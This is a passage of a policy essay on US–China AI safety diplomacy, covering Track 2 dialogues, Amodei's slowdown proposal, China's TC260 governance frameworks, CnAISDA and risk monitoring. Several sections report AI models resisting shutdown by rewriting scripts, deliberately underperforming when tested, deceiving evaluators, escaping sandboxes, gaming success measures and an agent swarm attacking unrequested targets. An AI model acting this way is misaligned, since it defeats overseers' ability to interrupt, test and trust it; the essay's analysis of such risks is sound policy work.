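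The report describes three kinds of harm. The first is that participants spend so much time discussing what powerful AI could do that they become more eager to build it. Discussing military uses is especially likely to have this effect because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. The report therefore suggests keeping military uses off the agenda.

The second harm is to the participants' reputations. Scientists who lose credibility at home by meeting Chinese counterparts are less able to persuade their compatriots about safety. During the Cold War, President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided the Pugwash Conferences because it feared accusations of dealing with communist stooges. Pugwash had also taken a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as sympathetic to communism. Others thought the conferences were too hostile to communism. Guest and colleagues recommend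 neutral funding, participants from several countries and a location such as Singapore or Switzerland.

The third is the leaking of technical knowledge about how to build stronger systems. This could do damage in several ways:

- Laboratories may refuse to send their people if they expect rivals to learn from them.
- The frontier may advance faster, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems.
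- More developers may gain the ability to build such systems, which makes coordination harder and a reckless developer more likely.

To prevent leaks, the report recommends that organisers ban technical specifics and keep to conceptual questions. But it also recommends technical discussion, including new research on alignment, because scientists find it easier to cooperate on problems that have right answers. Organisers who follow the first recommendation strictly will lose some of the benefit of the second.

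Guest and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is limited. They found three close precedents: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The handbooks they used on unofficial diplomacy deal mainly with violent conflicts. The harms they list are reasonable warnings, but they do not estimate how often any of these harms occurs.

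### The case for distance

Critics of engagement treat these dangers as reasons to stay away, or at least to keep talks narrow. Truss's objection was about legitimacy. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-33* includes a similar complaint, made in an opening statement, that China has co-opted organisations such as the UN so that they never address its human rights abuses. On this view, each summit Beijing attends helps it look like a responsible power without requiring any concessions.

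The same statement criticised the previous American administration for renewing a science and technology agreement with China, because it could give China more access to sensitive work. The objection was not about AI safety, but critics apply the same reasoning to it. Mahmood told the House committee that Chinese companies and the Communist Party were running an "escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI".

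If Mahmood is right, American laboratories have good reason to distrust Chinese visitors. But a company that can already extract a model's abilities by distillation (training its own model on the other model's answers) would learn little more from a conversation about red lines. The risk of leaks is greater when researchers exchange code or methods.

Bill Drexel raised another worry after Bletchley, that China might use safety talks to gain time. This would work only if the talks led American developers to hold back while Chinese developers did not. Bletchley restrained nobody, but an agreement to slow down could restrain only American developers if there were no way to check that China was keeping to it.

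The most practical objection concerns chips. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Someone who believes this will worry that American negotiators might relax the chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The worry is reasonable, because Chinese officials regularly raise the controls in the same speeches as AI safety, as Xi did in Shanghai in July 2026.

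But governments need not avoid AI safety talks with China altogether, because negotiators can discuss incidents or tests and refuse to discuss chips. Chhabra and Mahmood asked Congress to protect American technology, which is compatible with some kinds of safety dialogue. The people who come closest to rejecting cooperation altogether tend to see AI as a race with one winner. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which is true only if the winner can control the AI it has built.

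### Keeping a lead and negotiating from it

Anthropic, Chhabra's employer, has supported both distance from China and cooperation with it. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In May 2026 it argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid "squandering our advantage". Four months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that would eventually include China.

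*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI systems now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

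He does not want to halt training. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and he divides the plan into three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
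3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The steps need not come strictly in that order. Competition with China limits the second step. Bauschard reports that Amodei argues democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears this because those projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and because, if they escaped those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

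Amodei therefore wants to protect the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington in the essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wants action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from all these measures, so readers have reason to examine the argument closely.

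Other Americans want to combine a lead in AI with diplomacy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises a plan by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, to extend the American lead to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. The full version would also use the official US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The plan responds in part to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

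### Whether Amodei's two aims fit together

Amodei's aims fit together if one thinks of the American lead over China as time available for safety work. If American developers were seven months ahead, they could slow down by up to seven months in total to work on safety without falling behind. Chip controls extend the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. On this view, the United States needs no promise from China until the lead is used up.

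Amodei writes that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. If Mahmood's estimate of a seven-month lead over China is right, the lead would provide only seven of those 12 to 24 months. The other 5 to 17 months would have to come from a longer lead or from China's agreement.

Amodei's proposals so far would take much less time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, shifted the focus from the international level to American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

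In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates this. These are middle values from one group's model, and the uncertainty is wide. If they are roughly right, Amodei's measures fit within a seven-month lead because they cause little delay.

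Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would therefore reverse Amodei's order and have the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

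The American lead over China may shrink by less than the length of a slowdown. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* lists the reasons Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives for Chinese laboratories staying close to the frontier despite having few chips of their own: smuggled chips, rented access to American computing power abroad, and distillation. A developer that relies on distillation cannot copy a model that does not exist yet, so slower American progress would slow it too. If Chinese laboratories keep up this way, they are also less likely to pull ahead, which weakens Amodei's reason for limiting the slowdown.

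Bargaining is hard to fit into Amodei's plan, which *Diario TI* describes as coordinating with China on safety without abandoning the chip controls. Time that American developers spend on safety shortens the lead that American diplomats could use as leverage. The controls are useful in a negotiation only if the United States is prepared to relax them or to threaten something worse. China would gain American restraint, which is worth having if it fears an accident in an American laboratory, but it would also be agreeing to stay behind.

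In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) say that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They recommend that the United States use the threat of throttling to push China towards a mutual deal. Unlike a permanent ban, a threat gives China something to gain by agreeing. But it could also convince Beijing that the United States wants to cripple China whatever China does.

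Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent. The talks show that enemies can limit their most dangerous weapons while competing in everything else, and the United States did not have to sell the Soviet Union advanced technology to get an agreement. However, the two countries had roughly comparable nuclear forces by then. An AI agreement today would preserve one side's advantage, so the other side would be much harder to persuade.

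Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself more deeply by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that the same systems will obey their governments. This is unfair to the passage Bauschard quotes, in which Amodei mentions the alignment risks of Chinese projects before their military uses. A better criticism is that Amodei says American companies are preventing those risks, although his essay was prompted largely by an American company's failure to do so. He also writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. The danger of losing control of an AI system is therefore a weaker reason to prefer an American lead than he suggests, though this doesn't affect the military reason.

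The essay is therefore consistent as a plan for a slowdown of a few months in the United States. But a slowdown of several years would need China's consent, and the measures that protect the American lead make that consent harder to get.

### The Chinese reply

The foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering and the *Global Times*'s charge of a "Cold War playbook" did not address the details of the plan. The newspaper's editorial did make one argument about safety. It claimed, according to NDTV, that shutting China out of global AI innovation would significantly raise the risk of losing control of AI. This is plausible if Chinese laboratories, cut off from foreign safety research, repeat mistakes that others have learned to avoid. But selling China more chips would help it build dangerous systems as well as study them, so the argument does not support doing that.

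Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, questioned in KPBS's report how China could cooperate on frontier safety if the United States restricts its access to the necessary computing power. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked. Some cooperation, such as warning another country about an incident, requires no advanced chips. But testing or studying the largest models does require them, so the restrictions limit what China could contribute to more ambitious safety work.

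The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in his own essay that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He was referring to American companies, including Anthropic. Amodei fears a Chinese lead for much the same reason that Chen fears the American one. Neither is likely to be reassured by the other's good intentions, so an agreement would have to rest on limits that each side can check.

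Some Western readers thought Amodei's language would do more damage than his policies. Lorenzo Falcucci's letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being labelled a "grave danger". He cited a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats, but admitted that it did not cover political leaders. Leaders may well care more about the terms on offer. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

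### The facts in dispute

Evidence cannot settle every part of this argument. Truss would probably object to giving the Chinese government a place of honour even if the talks went well. But much of the disagreement depends on facts, and each camp tends to assume different ones:

| Question of fact | Engagement | Distance | Lead first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese regulators and developers act on the risks that Chinese scientists describe? | Enough to make talks worthwhile | Too little; the talks mainly serve other aims | Not enough to trust China with the lead |
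| Can rivals share safety work without strengthening each other? | Yes, if they choose the subjects carefully | Not reliably | Perhaps, while keeping chips and models apart |
| Could each side check that the other was keeping an agreement? | Yes, if governments invest in verification | No, so an agreement would bind only the honest side | Not yet, so a lead is the insurance |
| Is the American lead long enough to make AI safe? | No | It should be as long as possible, whatever safety requires | Yes for a first slowdown, and chip controls can extend it |

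The answers affect one another. If verification worked well, the United States would have less need for a lead as a safeguard, and the case for leading first would be more like the case for engagement. Without workable verification, any slowdown that outlasted the US lead, including one of the many years Lifland discusses, would mean letting China go ahead.

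## Whether Chinese safety statements are matched by policy and practice

If Chinese officials talked about AI safety mainly to impress foreigners, they would say less about it at home, and their guidance for Chinese companies would cover censorship but not loss of control. The bodies that discuss catastrophic risk would do little except attend conferences, and developers would give up neither time nor money for safety. Much of this was true of China in early 2025. By the autumn of 2026, the guidance did cover loss of control, but the rules that companies have to obey still mostly dealt with censorship and left it out.

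### How expert concern reached the leadership

Before the international dialogues began, some Chinese scientists already worried about losing control of AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. He and his co-authors wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Foreign researchers had made the same argument for years, but Sheehan considered the paper notable because of Gao's position. Gao advises the government on science and technology, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a study session on AI.

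In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, under Xue Lan, wrote in its ethical norms that AI should remain "always under human control". Xi Jinping adopted the phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and used it again in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. Two months later, TC260 copied the passage containing it almost word for word into its guidance for Chinese industry. However, Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by the phrase as the experts did. They had asked for "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thought the context suggested that by this they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

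The Party leadership's Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for a system to oversee AI safety, is similarly ambiguous. An accompanying official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but no extreme risks. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, then published an opinion article that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Both texts were read mainly by Chinese officials, so they are hard to explain as public relations for a foreign audience.

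Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly three months later that AI might develop beyond human control. A scientist with this concern therefore had access to the leaders, but that does not show he raised it in the briefing. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw signs in a recent speech by Xi that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) were influencing the leadership. They also thought the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

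The foreign and domestic audiences for these statements are hard to separate. Singer and colleagues argue that senior Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China by attending the Bletchley Park summit and signing the 2023 extinction statement. A Chinese scientist who signs a statement with foreigners may therefore be trying to persuade his own government, which pays attention to who is respected abroad.

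Most expert debate probably has less effect. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the government as having become much more cautious about AI rules while academics continue to argue intensely, apparently with limited influence. Only a minority of the experts focus on catastrophic risk. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the main concerns are still American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright in training data.

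Academics have some room to disagree with the government and with one another. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi had endorsed international audits of national AI rules that spring, although their government insists that each country should regulate in its own way. A year later all four were among the leaders of CnAISDA, so the disagreement had not damaged their standing. But it concerned technology and international rules, and a professor who attacked the political questions in China's chatbot tests would probably get into more trouble.

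### What the TC260 frameworks contain on loss of control

Since its 2023 rules on generative AI, the CAC has worked through TC260, the standards committee it supervises, rather than rush to issue new binding law. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in a Hong Kong newspaper, traces how the first two versions address loss of control. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from Chinese state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains what else changed.

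| Version | Loss of control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control | Mainly covers flaws in the technology and dangers in its use |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | More on effects on jobs and ethics |
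| 3.0, September 2026 | Some existing models already deceive testers or resist shutdown | Separate treatment of AI agents and robots |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) differs most from the other versions because it no longer treats the danger as hypothetical. It lists possible flaws in AI models, including taking permissions and resources nobody gave them, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities and refusing users' orders. It cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task, and of others that detected they were in a test and deliberately performed worse. In the most serious cases, models broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to get a better test score, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

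TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust its safety tests. The committee also wrote in the preface that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should monitor whether it exceeds their ability to predict and control it. The IDAIS scientists had said in Shanghai in July 2025 that some systems already undermined their creators' control. Their statement may have influenced the committee, or the committee may have reached its view from the incidents of 2026 alone.

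These passages are part of a very long list in which TC260 also covers biased data, false personal information, stolen computing power and robots that injure people. It names promoting innovation as the first priority. Under supply chains, it counts the export controls of "individual countries", which include American chip policy, among the risks inherent in AI. The same chapter covers models that deceive their testers. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that the list also includes illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, and that an appendix includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

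According to OhmyNews, TC260 would sort AI uses into five grades of risk, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, another appendix recommends controls that OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its risky actions, and its operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service. These are sensible precautions against hackers and ordinary faults. They would also limit an agent that pursued the wrong goal, unless it could get round them, as some models in TC260's own examples did.

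Chinese officials wanted both Chinese and foreign readers for the third framework. TC260 printed a full English translation in the same volume. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the framework the day after its release, when foreign reporters asked about American warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Xi was due to meet Donald Trump later that month, but TC260 had also published the earlier versions in September. It released the third at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, and state television explained it to Chinese companies.

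### What companies have to do

None of the frameworks is law. Wen told state television that the third version gives guidance, though regulators can measure companies against it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also described the second version as non-binding, but thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. A company can ignore the guidance on loss of control without breaking any rule, but it takes a risk with a regulator whose clearance it needs.

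China's binding AI rules still mostly concern content, and TC260's 2024 standard for chatbots has no test for deception or self-copying. Lawmakers later added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the revision created no new obligations for developers. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks either.

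Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, has admitted that testing lags behind the guidance. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website 央广网, Wang says that China urgently needs routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails. A regulator that cannot yet carry out these basic checks regularly is unlikely to detect a model that deliberately hides its abilities. In the same report, a researcher at a state institute describes the intended arrangement, in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

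The rules for agents are developing faster. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard, it requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and it leaves final decisions with the user. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that particular vigilance was needed against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first in the world.

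The content of that standard will matter more than its being first. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page report on agents published by TC260. The report mainly covers near-term risks such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that set off others, though it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. A similar standard would make agents safer to use in a bank, but it might do little about an agent that deceives its testers.

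TC260's working group on AI safety is also putting serious effort into rules for the domestic market. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting in May 2026.

CAICT has begun to test for some of the missing risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 it added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Three months earlier, it had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority. CAICT had also published the unflattering finding that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But CAICT is a think tank, and developers can still release models that do badly on its benchmark.

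The Chinese government can hold a model back. In 2023 companies postponed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out only after the rules took effect in August. Regulators were then worried in large part about political content. They are not publicly known to have stopped a model because it might deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen.

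### CnAISDA

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA alongside the Paris summit. After the Third Plenum, many observers had instead expected China to create an institute to test frontier models, as Britain and the United States had done. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA as more of a platform for engagement than a system of supervision.

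CnAISDA is a coalition centred on Tsinghua University. The other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which, like CAICT, is under the industry ministry. The center has little record in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues wonder whether it joined to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development. CnAISDA's leaders, who include Fu, Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou Bowen and CAICT's Wei Kai, are largely the same people who attend the international dialogues.

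A good deal of evidence suggests that CnAISDA was built for a foreign audience. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and it did not test models. Its Chinese name, roughly "China AI development and safety research network", puts development before safety, while its English name puts safety first.

Some of this has more charitable explanations. Canada and France also built their institutes out of existing organisations, and a coalition spares the government from choosing among rivals. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that the government supports CnAISDA. Several members test models under their own names, although Singer and colleagues found that the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. The network called in its founding document for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose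 "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", wording that goes well beyond China's binding rules.

CnAISDA cannot require a company to hand over a model, and a foreign institute that reaches an understanding with it cannot be sure that any Chinese developer will comply. It is useful mainly as a point of contact, since before 2025 a British official who wanted to discuss frontier risk with China had to guess which institution to call. The AI Frontiers article and the Carnegie paper by Singer and colleagues have the same authors, so they should count as one account, which dates from the network's first year.

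### What the companies promised

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework setting the thresholds at which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese company to sign. In December 2024 an industry alliance under CAICT published similar promises by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, companies renewed these promises under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, by then China's best-known developer, did not take part.

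AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had kept them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Western developers had done better at publishing frontier safety frameworks, which is the easiest commitment to check. By late 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had published one, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

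The Western record looks worse on restraint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. No company in the index scored above C- for its preparations against existential risk, and most scored D or lower.

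Outsiders can catch a company breaking a safety threshold only if the company has published it. Even if the company later weakens the threshold, publishing it has shown them what to look for. By this standard, Chinese developers were less open than the leading Western ones in 2025. It is harder to say whether they were also less careful, because no developer on either side had yet given up much to keep a promise.

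### The Shanghai framework and the monitoring results

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the most detailed Chinese safety plan, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Alongside it they published tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-copying, and collusion between systems.

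Each danger has a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A developer may release a model routinely if it is below the yellow line, and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. None of the recent models the two organisations tested crossed a red line, but some crossed a yellow one.

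Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that the Shanghai researchers' choice of risks and methods closely resembled British and American work. They also used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. This suggests that Chinese researchers can do the same kind of evaluation as Western ones, though AI Frontiers judges the field in China to be far less mature. Commercial developers in China did not have to follow the framework.

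Concordia AI also tracks how risky models are after release. Its monitoring platform, which *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces, covered 15 leading developers from several countries at its launch in 2025. For each model it combines tests of dangerous ability, such as exploiting a software vulnerability, with tests of safety, such as refusing harmful requests or resisting 31 methods of jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards). A capable model with weak safeguards gets a high risk index. The highest index in each area rose over the year to autumn 2025:

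| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The differences between companies only partly follow national lines. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then safer in the cyber, biological and chemical tests. Biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply in the American model Grok. However, the only two model families that stayed at low risk throughout, GPT and Claude, are both American. They were also the only ones that consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaking.

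The loss-of-control figures warrant caution because they are partly based on a test of honesty. About 30% of the models scored below 50 on that test. A dishonest model might mislead its overseers about its abilities, but a model can lie without being able to escape control.

The results for 2026 were worse overall. Concordia AI reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched a second version of the platform, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version uses different tests, they may account for part of that rise. The May result still casts doubt on whether official concern has influenced the laboratories. Developers appear to have made more progress on misuse, which is also where Chinese regulation concentrates.

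### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Z.ai published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability and worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

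The procedure resembles what the IDAIS scientists had proposed in London that April, when they asked for testing at agreed levels of cyber capability and early access for defenders. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its co-founder Tang Jie had each signed an earlier IDAIS statement. The dialogues may have influenced the company, but it also had a commercial reason to publicize its model as dangerously capable, and a two-week delay required little sacrifice.

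OpenAI and Anthropic placed tighter restrictions on their strongest hacking models, which organisations have to register to use. Z.ai's safeguards were temporary, and anybody could alter the model once it was published. The delay would have been stronger evidence of restraint if Z.ai had said beforehand which test result would stop the release.

The evidence from other Chinese companies is mixed. In August researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment. In October Concordia AI reported new curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from gaming the measure used to judge their success. Tsinghua CISS, which Fu Ying leads, has noted that DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, and Tang Jie now talk publicly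 about AGI and safety evaluation. In 2024 Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research, so these steps are progress from a low base.

### How much of the evidence comes from Concordia AI

Concordia AI takes part in the dialogue and also measures whether it works. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs the monitoring platform and reports on Chinese policy. Its annual survey is also the source of a figure in a Jewish World Review column, according to which the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

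Concordia AI has published considerable evidence against its own case, including that loss-of-control safety has stagnated and that the Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI lacks substance. Any distortion is more likely to come from its choice of what to cover. A newsletter about AI safety in China reports every standard and speech that touches on the subject, and its readers see much less of the far larger effort to put AI into Chinese factories, schools and offices. Sheehan quotes a saying popular among Chinese policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

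Chinese officials discuss loss of control at home, contrary to the claim that their safety talk is meant for foreign audiences. The best evidence for this does not depend on Concordia AI. Anyone can read TC260's text, and Wang Zhiwei told a Chinese audience that tests were missing, which did nothing for the country's image. The sceptics have the better case on obligations, because in late 2026 a Chinese developer could still release a model without showing that people would be able to stop it.

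### Acts that would settle the matter

Several decisions that outsiders could observe would move the argument much further than another statement:

- The mandatory standard for agents could require developers to show that a person can interrupt a running agent, and to test whether it behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching. A standard confined to identities, permissions and data leaks would favour the sceptics.
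- The CAC could add a pass mark for help with biological weapons, or for deceiving evaluators, to the registration procedure, as it already has one for refusing political questions.
- The government could give CnAISDA or another body staff, money and the legal right to test a frontier model before its release.
- A Chinese company that signed in Seoul could publish its thresholds and then withhold a profitable model that crossed one, for as long as the repair took.
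- Regulators could block a model for a danger that has nothing to do with politics.

The last of these would be the most convincing, since it would put China at some disadvantage in its race with the United States. It is also the one foreigners are most likely to miss. Chinese regulators often deal with companies in private, and outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked an unreleased model or its developer was running late.

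## Whether rival countries and laboratories can share safety work

A regulator that stopped a dangerous model would have learned how to recognise the danger, which would be useful to every other country. It might still keep its method secret, because safety research can also make AI more capable, and a good test for weapons knowledge reveals what the testers know about weapons.

### How safety research can help a rival

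A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. The method makes models better behaved and more useful, so a laboratory that taught it to a competitor would improve the competitor's product.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on safety:

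- The research may advance what the best models anywhere can do.
- It may help the rival catch up, either through the results or through knowledge and equipment that the partners share along the way.
- It may expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
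- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Cold War governments faced similar risks and sometimes cooperated anyway. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

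The risk also grows as the partners work more closely together. Testers who examine the same unreleased model together, as the American and British institutes have done, reveal much more to one another than governments that adopt the same safety goals and pursue them separately, as the signatories of a ministerial statement did in Seoul in 2024.

### Four areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues considered these risks in four areas where people have proposed or begun cooperation. Verification research studies how to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how they behave.

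| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

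They concluded that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, but they did not advise against cooperating on the other two. No rating in the table is higher than moderate.

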